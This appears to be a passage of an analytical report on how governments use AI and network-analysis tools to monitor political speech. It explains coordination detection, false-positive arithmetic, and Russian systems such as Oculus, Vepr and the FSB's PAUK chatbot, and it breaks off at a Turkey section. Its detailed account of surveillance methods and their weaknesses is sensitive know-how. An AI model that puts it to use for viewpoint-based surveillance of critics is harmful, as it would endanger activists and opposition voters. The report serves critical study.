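# When AI monitoring of political speech becomes a tool for incumbents

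## How the monitoring tools work and what they cannot tell apart

Governments in many countries build or buy software that monitors political speech on social media. The software collects public posts, labels some as false or hostile, and flags accounts that seem to act together. Officials usually justify it as a defense against disinformation (false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive), and above all against covert campaigns by foreign states. But the ministry, agency or police unit that runs the software answers to the incumbent, meaning the party, leader or coalition that holds executive power and could lose it. The posts it monitors include those of the opposition, which here means the parties, candidates, movements, journalists and citizens who publicly contest the incumbent. The incumbent therefore directs the body that decides which political speech is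 a threat, and has an interest in what that body decides.

Most monitoring systems work in five stages. They collect posts, classify them by topic, tone and truth, look for coordination between accounts, attribute the accounts to somebody, and act on the results. A person must choose the settings at each stage, and the software runs just as well on partisan choices as on fair ones. The tools are therefore dual use, meaning they can serve legitimate or abusive purposes without any technical change.

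### Collecting and classifying posts

A monitoring system starts with a list of search terms, which determines whose posts it can analyze. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.5 million posts from Twitter (now X), nearly all from October to December 2023. The posts came from a research program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. The dataset includes only posts that contained at least one term from a list about Palestine and another from a list about Israel. The compilers left out posts with derogatory keywords and posts about US politics. Although both lists included Hebrew and Arabic terms, 93.5% of the resulting posts were in English and 0.03% in Hebrew.

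Researchers made those choices to suit a research question, but a ministry makes similar choices for its own reasons. If its keyword list pairs the president's name with "corruption" or "resign", the database will fill with critics before any algorithm classifies anyone. A list of known foreign state outlets would capture a quite different group.

Next the software labels each post, usually by topic and sentiment (the tone a post takes towards a person or policy), and many systems also label falsity. Newer systems often give the post and a written definition of what to look for to a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can read, classify, summarise and write it on instruction. Elmas and colleagues used this method with OpenAI's GPT 5.2, asking which of 191 widely retweeted posts were misleading, and the model picked out 12. One of the researchers then checked those 12 against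 outside fact-checks, but this doesn't show how many misleading posts the model missed.

The most important setting at this stage is the definition. Elmas and colleagues counted a post as misleading if its claim was verifiably false, factually contested, or presented in a way that could mislead, for instance through selective omission. That definition is workable for a study of wartime rumours. If a government applied it, "factually contested" would cover a very wide range of claims, because a claim that a ministry hid a death toll becomes contested as soon as the ministry denies it. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that political truth claims are disputed, change over time and depend on context, and recommends that systems keep factual verification separate from the analysis of rhetoric and from normative judgment. "Harmful" is an even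 looser term, since what it covers can vary with political priorities, as *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) notes.

Tone is a poor guide to whether posts are misleading. Elmas and colleagues scored groups of accounts for toxic language, fear and misleading posts, and found no significant correlation between any two of the three. The group with the most toxic language, which mainly retweeted accounts affiliated with the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir, had spread none of the 12 misleading posts. A group that retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation had spread five of them, but its language was less toxic than that of ordinary users, so a filter for toxic language would have flagged the first group instead.

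Language models also have political leanings, though these are hard to measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested several models with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. The study sampled 300 configurations that varied the language, framing, instructions, answer format, option order and persona wording. Most models came out libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the result significantly. Giving a model a political role also changed its performance on later tasks, but the effect differed by task and dataset and did not simply follow from the role's place on the compass.

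A questionnaire score does not measure how often a model would call an opposition post false while passing a similar post from the government, so the study cannot show whom a given monitoring system favours. It does show that the instructions matter, and in a government system officials write the instructions and the public seldom sees them.

### How software finds accounts that act together

Coordination detection finds groups of accounts whose posts, links or timing are more alike than chance would explain. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a widely used method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that ordinary users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence points to coordination. The method needs no labelled examples of propaganda, and analysts can apply it to a new country or topic with little work.

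The software first builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link or hashtag. Each cell holds the number of times the account used the item. The software drops accounts with little activity, because two people who have each shared only one link provide almost no evidence. Pacheco and colleagues required at least five posts with images in one case study and at least ten retweets in another.

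The tools then give rare items more weight. If half the country shared the football result, two accounts that both shared it have nothing unusual in common. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 has a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by only ten has a weight of 6.9.

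Each row is now a list of numbers, or vector, and the software compares two rows by their cosine similarity. It multiplies the rows cell by cell, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The similarity is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

If two accounts have each shared five links once, with four links in common, the products add up to 4 before rarity weights are applied. Each vector has a length of √5, so the two lengths multiply to 5, and the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. The weights can change that figure a lot. If the four links that both accounts shared are rare (weight 6.9) and each account's remaining link is popular (1.1), the similarity rises to 0.99. If the four are popular and the remaining links are rare, it falls to 0.09.

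Somebody then has to decide how similar two accounts must be to count as linked. Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 1% of pairs in their study of images and the top 0.5% in their study of retweets. Elmas and colleagues kept only one in 100,000. Accounts that remain linked, directly or through others, form a cluster, and the clusters go to an analyst. A rule that keeps a fixed top share will always return some pairs, even in a week when nobody coordinated.

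The threshold is the most visible choice people make in using these tools, but there are others. The first of the eight steps in Pacheco and colleagues' method is to conjecture what suspicious behavior looks like. An operator who conjectures that government critics all push the same links will choose links as the trace to follow, and will probably find clusters of government critics.

### Why volunteers score the same as paid accounts

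Suppose the two accounts in the example belong to volunteers for an opposition candidate. The campaign office sends its members a list of links, and each volunteer posts four from the list and one of their own. Now suppose a contractor runs both accounts for money, using a client's list. The table contains the same numbers in both cases, so the similarity is 0.8 either way. No calculation can distinguish the two cases from this table, because the table contains no information about payment, deception or identity. The weighting puts small movements at a further disadvantage, because a page about a local rally circulates among few accounts and so counts for more than a national news story.

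Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish the intent or authenticity of coordination, and they give social movements that agree on a hashtag as an example of benign coordination. In one analysis, around the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on October 22 had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called "Backfire Trump", which tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Some of the app's claims did not match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit. An analyst could reasonably call that cluster a petition or an automated campaign with unreliable facts, and the similarity score is consistent with either description.

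A fixed threshold is also more likely to flag people by chance if they post a lot. Silva and colleagues measured how similar two accounts would look if they picked items at random, given how active the accounts are and how popular each item is. They shuffled the items among the accounts and recalculated the similarity many thousands of times to build a null model, which shows the similarity that chance alone produces. In their data on a Cuban operation, the typical chance similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500. Two real pairs in that dataset both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged all four accounts. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

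A system that uses a null model is therefore much fairer to enthusiasts than one that uses a raw threshold. But it does not protect the two volunteers, because the null model tests whether accounts act independently, and people who work from the same mailing list do not act independently.

### Attributing accounts and acting on them

Attribution, the judgement about who is behind a group of accounts, needs a different kind of evidence, and its vocabulary comes from the platforms. "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is Facebook's term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. The company, now Meta, dates its public reporting on such threats to 2017 and says in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) that it focused on this behavior first. Meta's *October 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines it as coordinated efforts to manipulate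 public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the center of the operation. Because the rule is about conduct, a network can break it while posting only true statements, and real people who repeat a falsehood under their own names do not break it.

"Inauthentic" is the most important word in that definition, but similarity scores provide the least information about it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties that can occur in any combination. For example, activists can coordinate openly, and one person can run a single fake account. The paper reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but "only limited results" in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination or harmless from harmful.

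Public profiles can provide some evidence of coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a network of 68 accounts in which 21 had machine-generated usernames, often with empty biographies and follower counts that suggested the followers had been bought. Platforms' internal data provides stronger evidence. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that ran a gift-card fraud. A small number of devices connected to a disproportionate number of those accounts, and although the accounts appeared to come from many countries, Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. In another case, registration data helped expose 575,000 dormant accounts that had posted little or nothing.

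A government that works only from public posts has none of this evidence. It can ask the platform for it, compel the platform to hand it over, or guess. The agency also chooses how much evidence to require before it records a name, and academic practice suggests what a careful standard looks like. The largest cluster that Elmas and colleagues found mostly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but they still wrote that confirming state sponsorship would take further evidence. An agency may accept less if its minister wants to hear that protests are foreign-run.

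In the last stage, the government acts. It can rebut a post publicly, flag it (report it to the platform for possible removal or reduced reach), order it blocked, or refer its author to the police. Someone decides how certain the agency must be before each step, and whether the person affected is told and can appeal. Errors that do little damage in a briefing paper can lead to someone losing an account or being detained if the same list goes to a prosecutor.

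Elmas and colleagues also simulated what happens when a moderator removes accounts. They first removed the 30 accounts that had most often retweeted the 12 posts already identified as misleading. This eliminated 37% of the coordinated retweets of those posts and silenced five of the posts entirely. They then removed the 30 most active amplifiers of popular posts in general, as a moderator might do without knowing which posts were misleading. This silenced none of the 12 and mainly affected accounts that were spreading advocacy, so an authority that acts on coordination without first checking content will tend to remove campaigners.

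Real users who associate with a fake network risk being removed along with it. Meta takes down each adversarial network as a whole, including authentic accounts that are "directly involved", according to its 2021 report. This is a reasonable way for a company enforcing its terms of service to stop a network from regrowing, but someone again has to judge whether a real supporter was directly involved or merely enthusiastic.

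### How many marked accounts are innocent

Even a detector that rarely errs can produce a list made up mostly of innocent people, because covert accounts are rare. The relevant measure is precision, the share of marked accounts that the detector marked correctly. It follows from three numbers:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here s is the share of covert accounts the detector catches, f is the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags (the false positive rate), and p is the share of all accounts that are covert.

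A hypothetical country has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are covert. Its detector catches 95% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which would be an excellent result in most published tests. It correctly flags 9,500 accounts, but it also flags 199,800 of the 9,990,000 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are covert, is 9,500 out of 209,300, or about 4.5%.

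The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the accounts were covert. Covert accounts are often this common in test sets. In one of the nine datasets that Silva and colleagues used, about an operation from the United Arab Emirates, they outnumbered ordinary accounts by six to one after filtering. A vendor who quotes precision from such a set may be honest and still leave a minister with a badly wrong idea of how many accounts on the list are covert.

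Real errors cluster, but the calculation so far spreads them evenly. Suppose 100,000 of the innocent accounts belong to organised campaign volunteers, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them because they share links from the same lists. The 30% is an illustrative assumption, though one of the tests described below suggests it is plausible.

| False positive rate | Covert accounts marked | Volunteers marked | Other innocent accounts marked | Precision |
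|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for everyone | 9,500 | 2,000 | 197,800 | 4.5% |
| 30% for volunteers, 2% for others | 9,500 | 30,000 | 197,800 | 4.0% |
| 30% for volunteers, 0.1% for others | 9,500 | 30,000 | 9,890 | 19.2% |

The number of volunteers on the list grows fifteenfold between the first two rows, but precision barely changes, so an auditor who looked only at precision would miss the increase. The last row is more troubling because volunteers make up 61% of the list, even though the engineers have cut errors among ordinary users to a twentieth of their earlier level and precision has more than quadrupled. A detector that improves in general but doesn't learn to separate volunteers from covert accounts gradually becomes a detector of organised politics.

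Which party's volunteers end up on the list depends on the earlier settings. If the search terms collect criticism of the government, most of the organised accounts in the database will belong to the opposition.

### Tests on legitimate groups

Few studies have checked detectors against legitimate groups that coordinate. In an early one, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers, and a random set of users. For each community and each day, they drew six networks, linking accounts that retweeted one another or that posted the same text, hashtag, link, mention or retweet within one minute. They then fed seven statistics from each network, such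 as the number of linked accounts and the size of the largest cluster, into a standard classifier to predict whether the activity came from a state campaign.

When the classifier had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities, it was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines precision with the share of campaigns caught, and its maximum is 1.) A monitoring agency faces campaigns and communities that the classifier has not seen before. On those, the best F1 score was 0.71 and precision was 0.60, with one campaign for every three legitimate communities. With one for every nine, precision on the same weekly data fell to 0.28. Working backwards from these figures gives a false positive rate of very roughly 20% to 30%. The estimate is crude because the published numbers are averages over many runs and the unit is a community's activity over a week, but it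 shows that the rate for legitimate organised groups can be far higher than the 2% in the example.

Vargas and colleagues then looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. Three had an obvious cause. Members of Congress reacted together to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and to the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and British members of Parliament all marked Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no explanation for the other seven days. They concluded that the method needed more work before anyone deployed it at scale, and that coordination is better treated as a spectrum than as a yes-or-no property.

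That study is six years old and its classifier was simple. Newer methods are statistically much more careful, but their results remain uneven. The best variant that Silva and colleagues tried averaged an AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen covert account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 for one Iranian operation, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than covert ones. An agency facing a new operation does not know in advance how well the method will work on it.

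*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested 26 known operations and concluded that a dense cluster in a coordination network "is not evidence of coordination". The algorithms found a group denser than chance in nearly every dataset, whether or not that group was the operation. With one kind of trace at a time, the paper's method outperformed earlier ones, reaching a median F1 of 0.62 for reposts in the best case, although it had the advantage of being given the operation's size. With seven kinds of trace pooled, median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the null model. The groups it returned consisted mostly of ordinary accounts and showed a stronger coordination signal than the real operations did.

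The choice of null model also has a large effect on the results. The share of datasets in which detection should be easy ranged from 36% to 84%, depending on whether the researchers treated daily routines, or a rush to share a viral post, as chance or as synchrony. Iannucci and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which Pantè and others added ordinary control accounts to data that earlier studies had interpreted as coordination between states. The statistical evidence for that coordination then disappeared.

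Whether a coordinated group can be detected depends on its size and its signal strength, μ, which is the average amount by which pairs inside the group exceed the coordination score expected by chance. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, Iannucci and colleagues show that no test is reliable when μ is below √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 20 needs a signal of at least about 0.81 to be reliably detected, while a group of 200 needs only about 0.20. Because this threshold falls as groups get larger, a government looking for covert operations will find a small, disciplined team the hardest to detect and a large movement with a mailing list among the easiest.

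Elmas and colleagues ran such a search with a strict threshold, which left 11 groups with 541 accounts. Three of the groups contained misleading posts that circulated widely, and most of the others were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One group had copied a request for satellite internet in Gaza during a communications blackout. Another had posted a call for US lawmakers to press for de-escalation, taken from an official campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation.

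In the Quaker case, the accounts had posted almost nothing original apart from the template and had retweeted heavily. Elmas and colleagues thought that someone might have used a network of bots, but they could not confirm it. A single cluster can contain a lawful campaign, a public sponsor and possibly fake amplifiers. The researchers warn that treating coordination as a sign of harm would misjudge most of the groups they found and could suppress legitimate collective action.

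None of these studies measured how often a detector flags a political party's volunteers, which is the rate that matters most when an incumbent uses these tools. The closest groups they covered were legislators, academics and ordinary users.

### Networks that governments run themselves

Still, detection tools have had real successes, some of them against incumbents. At least five of the ten campaigns in Vargas and colleagues' data, including those from Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Honduras, targeted the public in their own country. Without detection tools, citizens in such places would have little way to learn that apparent crowds of government supporters were paid.

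Nicaragua is among the best documented cases. In October 2021, days before the November 7 general election, Meta removed 896 Facebook accounts, 362 Instagram accounts, 132 pages and 24 groups, which it linked to the government and the ruling party, the Sandinista National Liberation Front. DFRLab's *Multi-platform troll farm linked to Nicaraguan government* (2021) quotes Meta as saying that employees of the state telecommunications regulator ran most of the operation from the postal service's headquarters in Managua, while smaller clusters operated from other institutions, including the Supreme Court and the social security institute. The office of Vice President Rosario Murillo, who was also the government's spokesperson, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to a report in Daily Sabah. Meta had already removed government-linked networks from Ethiopia, Uganda, Sudan, Thailand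 and Azerbaijan that year, according to the same report.

Such networks have since started using AI themselves. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a domestic network in Pakistan that promoted the central government and used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate realistic video.

The public has to take much of this on trust, because outsiders cannot inspect the company data used to identify a building in Managua. Public reporting provided some outside support: Meta found part of the network after reviewing it and another part through its own investigation. Meta could expose the network because it had access to account data and was independent of the people under investigation. A Nicaraguan state agency with the same software would have answered to the government that was running the accounts.

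## Russia: a censor's system built to find discontent

Russia's main internet censor is Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for communications and media. Most of what outsiders know about how it monitors political speech comes from one hack. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, Belarusian hackers who oppose their government, announced that they had taken more than two terabytes of files from the General Radio Frequency Center (GRFC), the part of Roskomnadzor that monitors the internet. They gave the files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and several Russian outlets. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* gives the fullest account of the monitoring software. The GRFC confirmed the attack but said the hackers had not reached classified information, and it did not answer the journalists' questions about what the files contained.

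The incumbent is President Vladimir Putin. The opposition includes supporters of Alexei Navalny, the politician who died in prison in 2024, as well as exiled news outlets and people who complain online about the war or their local hospital.

### What the staff already did by hand

The planned software was meant to take over work that people were already doing. The center had about 5,000 employees and a 2022 budget of 20.5 billion rubles ($280.6 million), according to Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex*. IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* describes staff looking for criticism of Putin from 8:30 each morning, partly by hand and partly with Brand Analytics, a commercial monitoring service. Their search terms included "bald dwarf", "PutinIsThief" and, in posts about Putin, the word "palace". In the autumn of 2022 they found more than 1,000 critical messages a week.

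The center also told the presidential administration about every message that mentioned a mass event. One note covered a rally against hospital cuts in Shadrinsk and a picket to save an oceanarium in Murmansk.

Much of this material circulated on an internal messaging app with about 1,000 registered users, including police, prosecutors, the National Guard and the president's office. Meduza describes a chat called "Protest Moods", where staff posted links to planned protests and daily reports based on 546 national and 3,000 regional accounts. The center also wrote 804 recommendations that the Justice Ministry declare a person or organisation a "foreign agent", a legal status the state uses to discredit critics. Meduza received that status two days after the center recommended it.

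The software was simple. For news media, a program searched for keywords and produced a card for each suspected violation, which an operator then accepted or rejected. One new analyst reported drawing up at least 100 cards a day. For social media, the automatic search covered only six platforms, including VKontakte and YouTube, while staff checked Telegram, Instagram, TikTok and others by hand. When their superiors asked for creative ways to improve the work, one employee replied that they were already too busy.

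### The planned system

The center wanted to replace these separate tools with a single system. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, would download text, audio, images and video from social networks, news sites and search results. It would pass them to the Unified Analysis Module, a set of neural networks that looks for banned content and produces forecasts. Three components would divide the analysis.

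MIR would handle text. Its developers wanted it to pick out names and the tone of each mention, group posts by story, find copies of blocked sites, and trace a story to its first source. It would also predict how far a post would spread and estimate the age, sex, education and income of its audience.

Oculus would process images and video, with a planned capacity of 200,000 images a day. Its list of violations covered terrorism, drugs and suicide methods, but also calls for demonstrations, approval of demonstrations, and caricatures of the president. The labels for its training images included Putin as a crab, a moth and a vampire. Photos of Navalny and his team were among the cues for "calls for disorderly conduct". On February 17, 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, officials added the entries on insulting the president and overthrowing the government. According to IStories,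 internal presentations listed recognizing protest activity as the main goal of Oculus.

Vepr, which means "wild boar", would find "points of information tension", meaning publications that could set off a public reaction. It would forecast how each one might spread and become an "information threat", and alert the security agencies. The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* reports that Vepr was also supposed to publish denials automatically.

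The technical documents justify Vepr by citing perestroika, the Soviet reforms of the 1980s, as proof that dormant grievances grow quickly once somebody promotes them. They advise acting against the people who distribute information rather than those who read it, and checking media outlets' funding for grounds to call them foreign agents. Vepr's developers also had to agree with the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, on a model of whom to protect and who counts as a violator.

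The center planned to run a large number of fake accounts to see inside closed groups. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* describes the same accounts as a way to amplify official media. If the center used them that way, it would be running the kind of covert network that other governments buy software to detect.

### A list of 101 topics

IStories published a list of 101 topics for Vepr. Staff were already compiling reports on many of them partly by hand. The list mixes crimes, falsehoods and opinions, often under a single heading.

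The censor lists fifteen topics under "knowingly false information" about the war, including the killing of civilians, Russian losses, mass mobilisation and calls for protest. A call for protest makes no factual claim, so it cannot be false. Reports of civilian deaths can be true or false, but the list does not separate them. Putin ordered a partial mobilisation in September 2022.

The heading "monitoring of illegal information" covers child pornography, the investigative outlet The Insider, the Russian-language sites of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and "the entire network of supporters of A. Navalny". The heading "destabilization of Russian society" covers religious conflict and separatism, as well as criticism of schools, healthcare, the police and the standard of living. Vepr's stated priorities included "manipulation of public opinion", and one of the examples was the "non-systemic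 opposition", the politicians whom the Kremlin keeps out of official politics.

Insulting the president and criticising his activities are separate topics on the list, so whoever wrote it knew the difference and wanted to track both. Another 11 topics cover the public mood in each of the eight federal districts, in Moscow, in annexed Crimea and in the country as a whole.

A few of the 101 topics concern foreign activity, such as the influence of neighbouring states, but none concerns fake or coordinated accounts, the usual justification for monitoring software elsewhere. Vepr is a tool for viewpoint-based surveillance, which selects people by the opinions they express. It would be working as intended if it flagged a nurse who is angry about hospital cuts, which would be an error for a detector of covert foreign accounts.

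### What the accuracy figures measure

An internal presentation included accuracy figures for January 2022 comparing the Unified Analysis Module's neural networks with the older method, which matched posts against keyword dictionaries.

| Type of text | Unified Analysis Module | Keyword dictionaries on social networks |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
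| ISIL (Islamic State) | 14% | 27% |
| Right Sector (a Ukrainian nationalist group) | 20% | 30% |
| Hizb ut-Tahrir | Analysis under way | 43% |

Each figure measures precision, the share of automatic finds that a human then confirmed. An operator who checked 100 items that the neural networks had marked as ISIL content would have confirmed 14. The figures do not show how much banned material the software missed. The center's own staff decided which finds were correct, so a high score would mean that the software agreed with the censors.

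The neural networks did worse than the keyword lists on three of the five topics that have figures for both. The comparison is rough because, according to the leaked files, the neural networks worked on results from the search engine Yandex, while the keyword lists ran on social networks. Still, both methods did badly on the two political or militant organisations for which both were scored. One likely reason is that news reports, jokes and condemnations all use an organisation's name, while people selling drugs tend to use stock phrases. Criticism of Putin would probably have posed the same problem, but the table has no figures for it.

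The center expected a combined system to reach at least 65% precision by December 2022. Better precision would save operators time but would not protect the opposition, because a perfect detector of "criticism of the president" would produce a complete list of critics.

### What exists now

The leak shows that much of the planned software was not yet working. In 2022 the neural networks were searching for the first five topics in the table. Staff spent that summer labelling examples of calls for "riots" as training material, but IStories found no sign that the networks could yet detect such calls. Most of MIR's more ambitious functions, such as tracing how information spreads, did not exist. The company building MIR had two employees, according to a business database.

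Oculus had reached the demonstration stage in February 2022, when it recognised banned symbols, cut wrists, people riding on the outside of trains and a person in a mask. The demonstration included no results on protests. Vepr existed as a research report from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and a set of technical documents. Meduza gave its launch date as July 2023, while IStories gave it as the end of 2024.

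Evidence since then comes mainly from officials. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) reported that the contract for Oculus allowed only four months for the work, a deadline experts told journalists was impossible to meet. The center nevertheless announced in February 2023 that Oculus was running and could analyse more than 200,000 images a day, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023). That figure had already appeared in the plans, so it may be a specification rather than a measurement. The center contrasted it with the 106 illegal images a day that staff had processed by hand, but the 200,000 includes every image scanned, while the 106 includes only violations.

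Outside accounts from 2025 and 2026 treat both systems as operational. *Social Media in Russia* (Garina, 2025) reports an official claim that Vepr can find threatening content within minutes. www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026) lists both systems as in use and quotes the head of Roskomnadzor as saying that AI had cut the time to detect banned content from 48 hours to six. But www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor to Start Using AI to Search for Prohibited Information Online* (2024) put the 2023 detection time at about three hours. These figures come without definitions and can't all measure the same thing.

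Roskomnadzor also blocked 1.289 million web pages in 2025, 59% more than the year before. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) attributes all of these blocks to Oculus and Vepr and says the systems are about 60% effective, without explaining what that measures. The source may be biased because Ukraine is at war with Russia, and other explanations for the increase are at least as good. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026) pointed to better text and image analysis, but also to laws that now ban more kinds of content. For example, blocked material about tools for getting around censorship rose by 1,235% after new restrictions on advertising them.

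Oculus and Vepr are therefore probably running in some form. It is unknown how well either recognises political content, and there is no public evidence that Vepr can forecast a protest. A machine-learning specialist who sat on the center's expert council told IStories that a coin flip would probably be more accurate.

### PAUK, an assistant for the security service

The FSB wanted a more ambitious system than a censor's filter. Its Second Service is officially responsible for protecting the constitutional order and fighting terrorism, but is also its main unit for suppressing the opposition. Journalists have linked the unit to the poisonings of Navalny and another opposition politician, Vladimir Kara-Murza. In December 2025 hackers broke into Mikord, a technology company in Kazan. The files they stole included plans for a system called PAUK, the Russian word for "spider". IStories' *AI at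 the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) made the plans public in July 2026.

IStories concluded that the FSB's Second Service was the likely user. The evidence is strong, because the contractors were to test the system at the Service's Moscow address and one of the Service's deputy commanders had to approve the work schedule. The formal customer was another FSB unit, which hired a research institute under the FSB, which hired Mikord.

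PAUK was to run on two networks. On the first, which had internet access, a crawler would collect news from a list of websites and Telegram channels. A duty officer would edit the items, rate them from one to five, and choose which to include in a daily briefing for the FSB's leaders. Officers could also set up alerts, and the documents give "a demonstration near the embassy" as an example.

Approved items would then move to the second network, which had no connection to the internet. There PAUK would combine them with the FSB's own reports, scans and databases, and officers would ask a chatbot about all of it. An answer about a "person of interest" could include a full name, date of birth, region, phone number, license plate and make of car. An officer who read about a protest could ask who was behind it and get a phone number, if the closed data contained one. The FSB expected 30 users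 at first and perhaps 400 later.

The documents do not name the closed databases. A source familiar with the FSB told IStories about a central database that holds rumours, reports and information from criminal cases. A former FSB officer had earlier described a separate Second Service database of activists and protesters, with their photos and phone numbers. PAUK might have drawn on either database, but no document shows that it would have.

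To help the developers, the FSB gave Mikord its real briefings from January 2024 to June 2025, which contained nearly 5,000 news items. More than 550 of them, over 10%, came from independent outlets, most of which the state has driven into exile. In the first half of 2025, Activatica, which covers civic activism and repression, supplied 244 items, or one in six. A June 2024 briefing used Activatica's reports on a protest against utility charges in Ufa, a Moscow neighbourhood's appeal against a packaging plant, and daily protests in a northern village that was losing its ambulance station.

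The chatbot was to use Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, even though Russia has designated Meta an "extremist organization". Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. It therefore suited a closed network, where Meta could neither see how the FSB used it nor switch it off. The press freedom group RSF (Reporters Without Borders) wants governments to make AI developers identify their state clients, audit how they use the technology and cut off those who abuse it. Such a rule would have helped little here, because the FSB did not need to become Meta's client.

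PAUK failed for more ordinary reasons. In the autumn of 2025, after about a year and a half of work, a manager noted in Mikord's task tracker that the project was suspended. A colleague replied, "Goodbye, project…" An unnamed source familiar with the work told IStories that the company could not deliver on time, and an unnamed specialist who reviewed the files thought the team lacked experience with language models. The Second Service's briefings contain signs that it was already using another monitoring tool, the Russian commercial product Kribrum.

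### How far the shortages protected anyone

Roskomnadzor and the FSB both wanted more than they could build. In 2020 a manager at the center predicted that outside experts in neural networks would refuse to help, because there was no money and the agency had a bad reputation among programmers. His deputy suggested offering them introductions to powerful people and "our friendship". In 2022 another manager wrote that the specialists the center needed were busy with government work connected to the war. The council member who compared Vepr to a coin flip thought the plan was feasible but absurdly expensive, since several hundred human moderators could do the job for far less.

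These shortages limited automated analysis much more than repression, because keyword searches, a large staff and broad laws were enough to prosecute people and remove posts on a large scale. DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023) cites the human rights project Network Freedoms, which counted 779 prosecutions for online activity in 2022, before Oculus had officially launched. According to Meduza, an internal report recorded that 150,000 social media posts were removed in the first ten months of the full-scale war.

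The state has also budgeted for cruder tools. Roskomnadzor's plan for 2026 sets aside 2.27 billion rubles for a machine-learning filter for internet traffic, about 39 times the value of the 2022 contract for Oculus. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* reports that the center has confirmed using AI to detect and block VPNs, the encrypted connections that people use to get around censorship. Other measures hardly need AI. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes mobile internet shutdowns as routine across the country, and in March 2026 they reached central Moscow. The official reason is the threat of Ukrainian drones.

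The skills shortage may not last, either. In 2022 the center needed people to label thousands of examples for each new topic. A current language model can work from a written description instead. PAUK shows that an agency using a free model still needs engineers who can connect it to the agency's data, but a more competent contractor might have made that connection even in 2025.

Censorship also limits what the monitors can find. In September 2022 the center cut its reports on criticism of Putin from daily to weekly, because the state had blocked most of the sources that published it. *The Great Russian Firewall*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that the authorities tolerate some pro-war bloggers who criticise the army because silencing them would close one of the last channels of information about the mood among soldiers and their families. It predicts that further restrictions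 will make people censor themselves more and make protests harder to foresee. Better software would not solve this, because it can only analyse what people are still willing to post.

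## Turkey: a disinformation law and a presidential fact-checking center

Turkey's opposition, unlike Russia's, can still win elections. Ekrem İmamoğlu was elected mayor of Istanbul and is now a jailed presidential candidate. The incumbent is President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose Justice and Development Party (AKP) has governed since 2002. Besides İmamoğlu's Republican People's Party (CHP), the opposition includes smaller parties, independent news outlets and rights groups.

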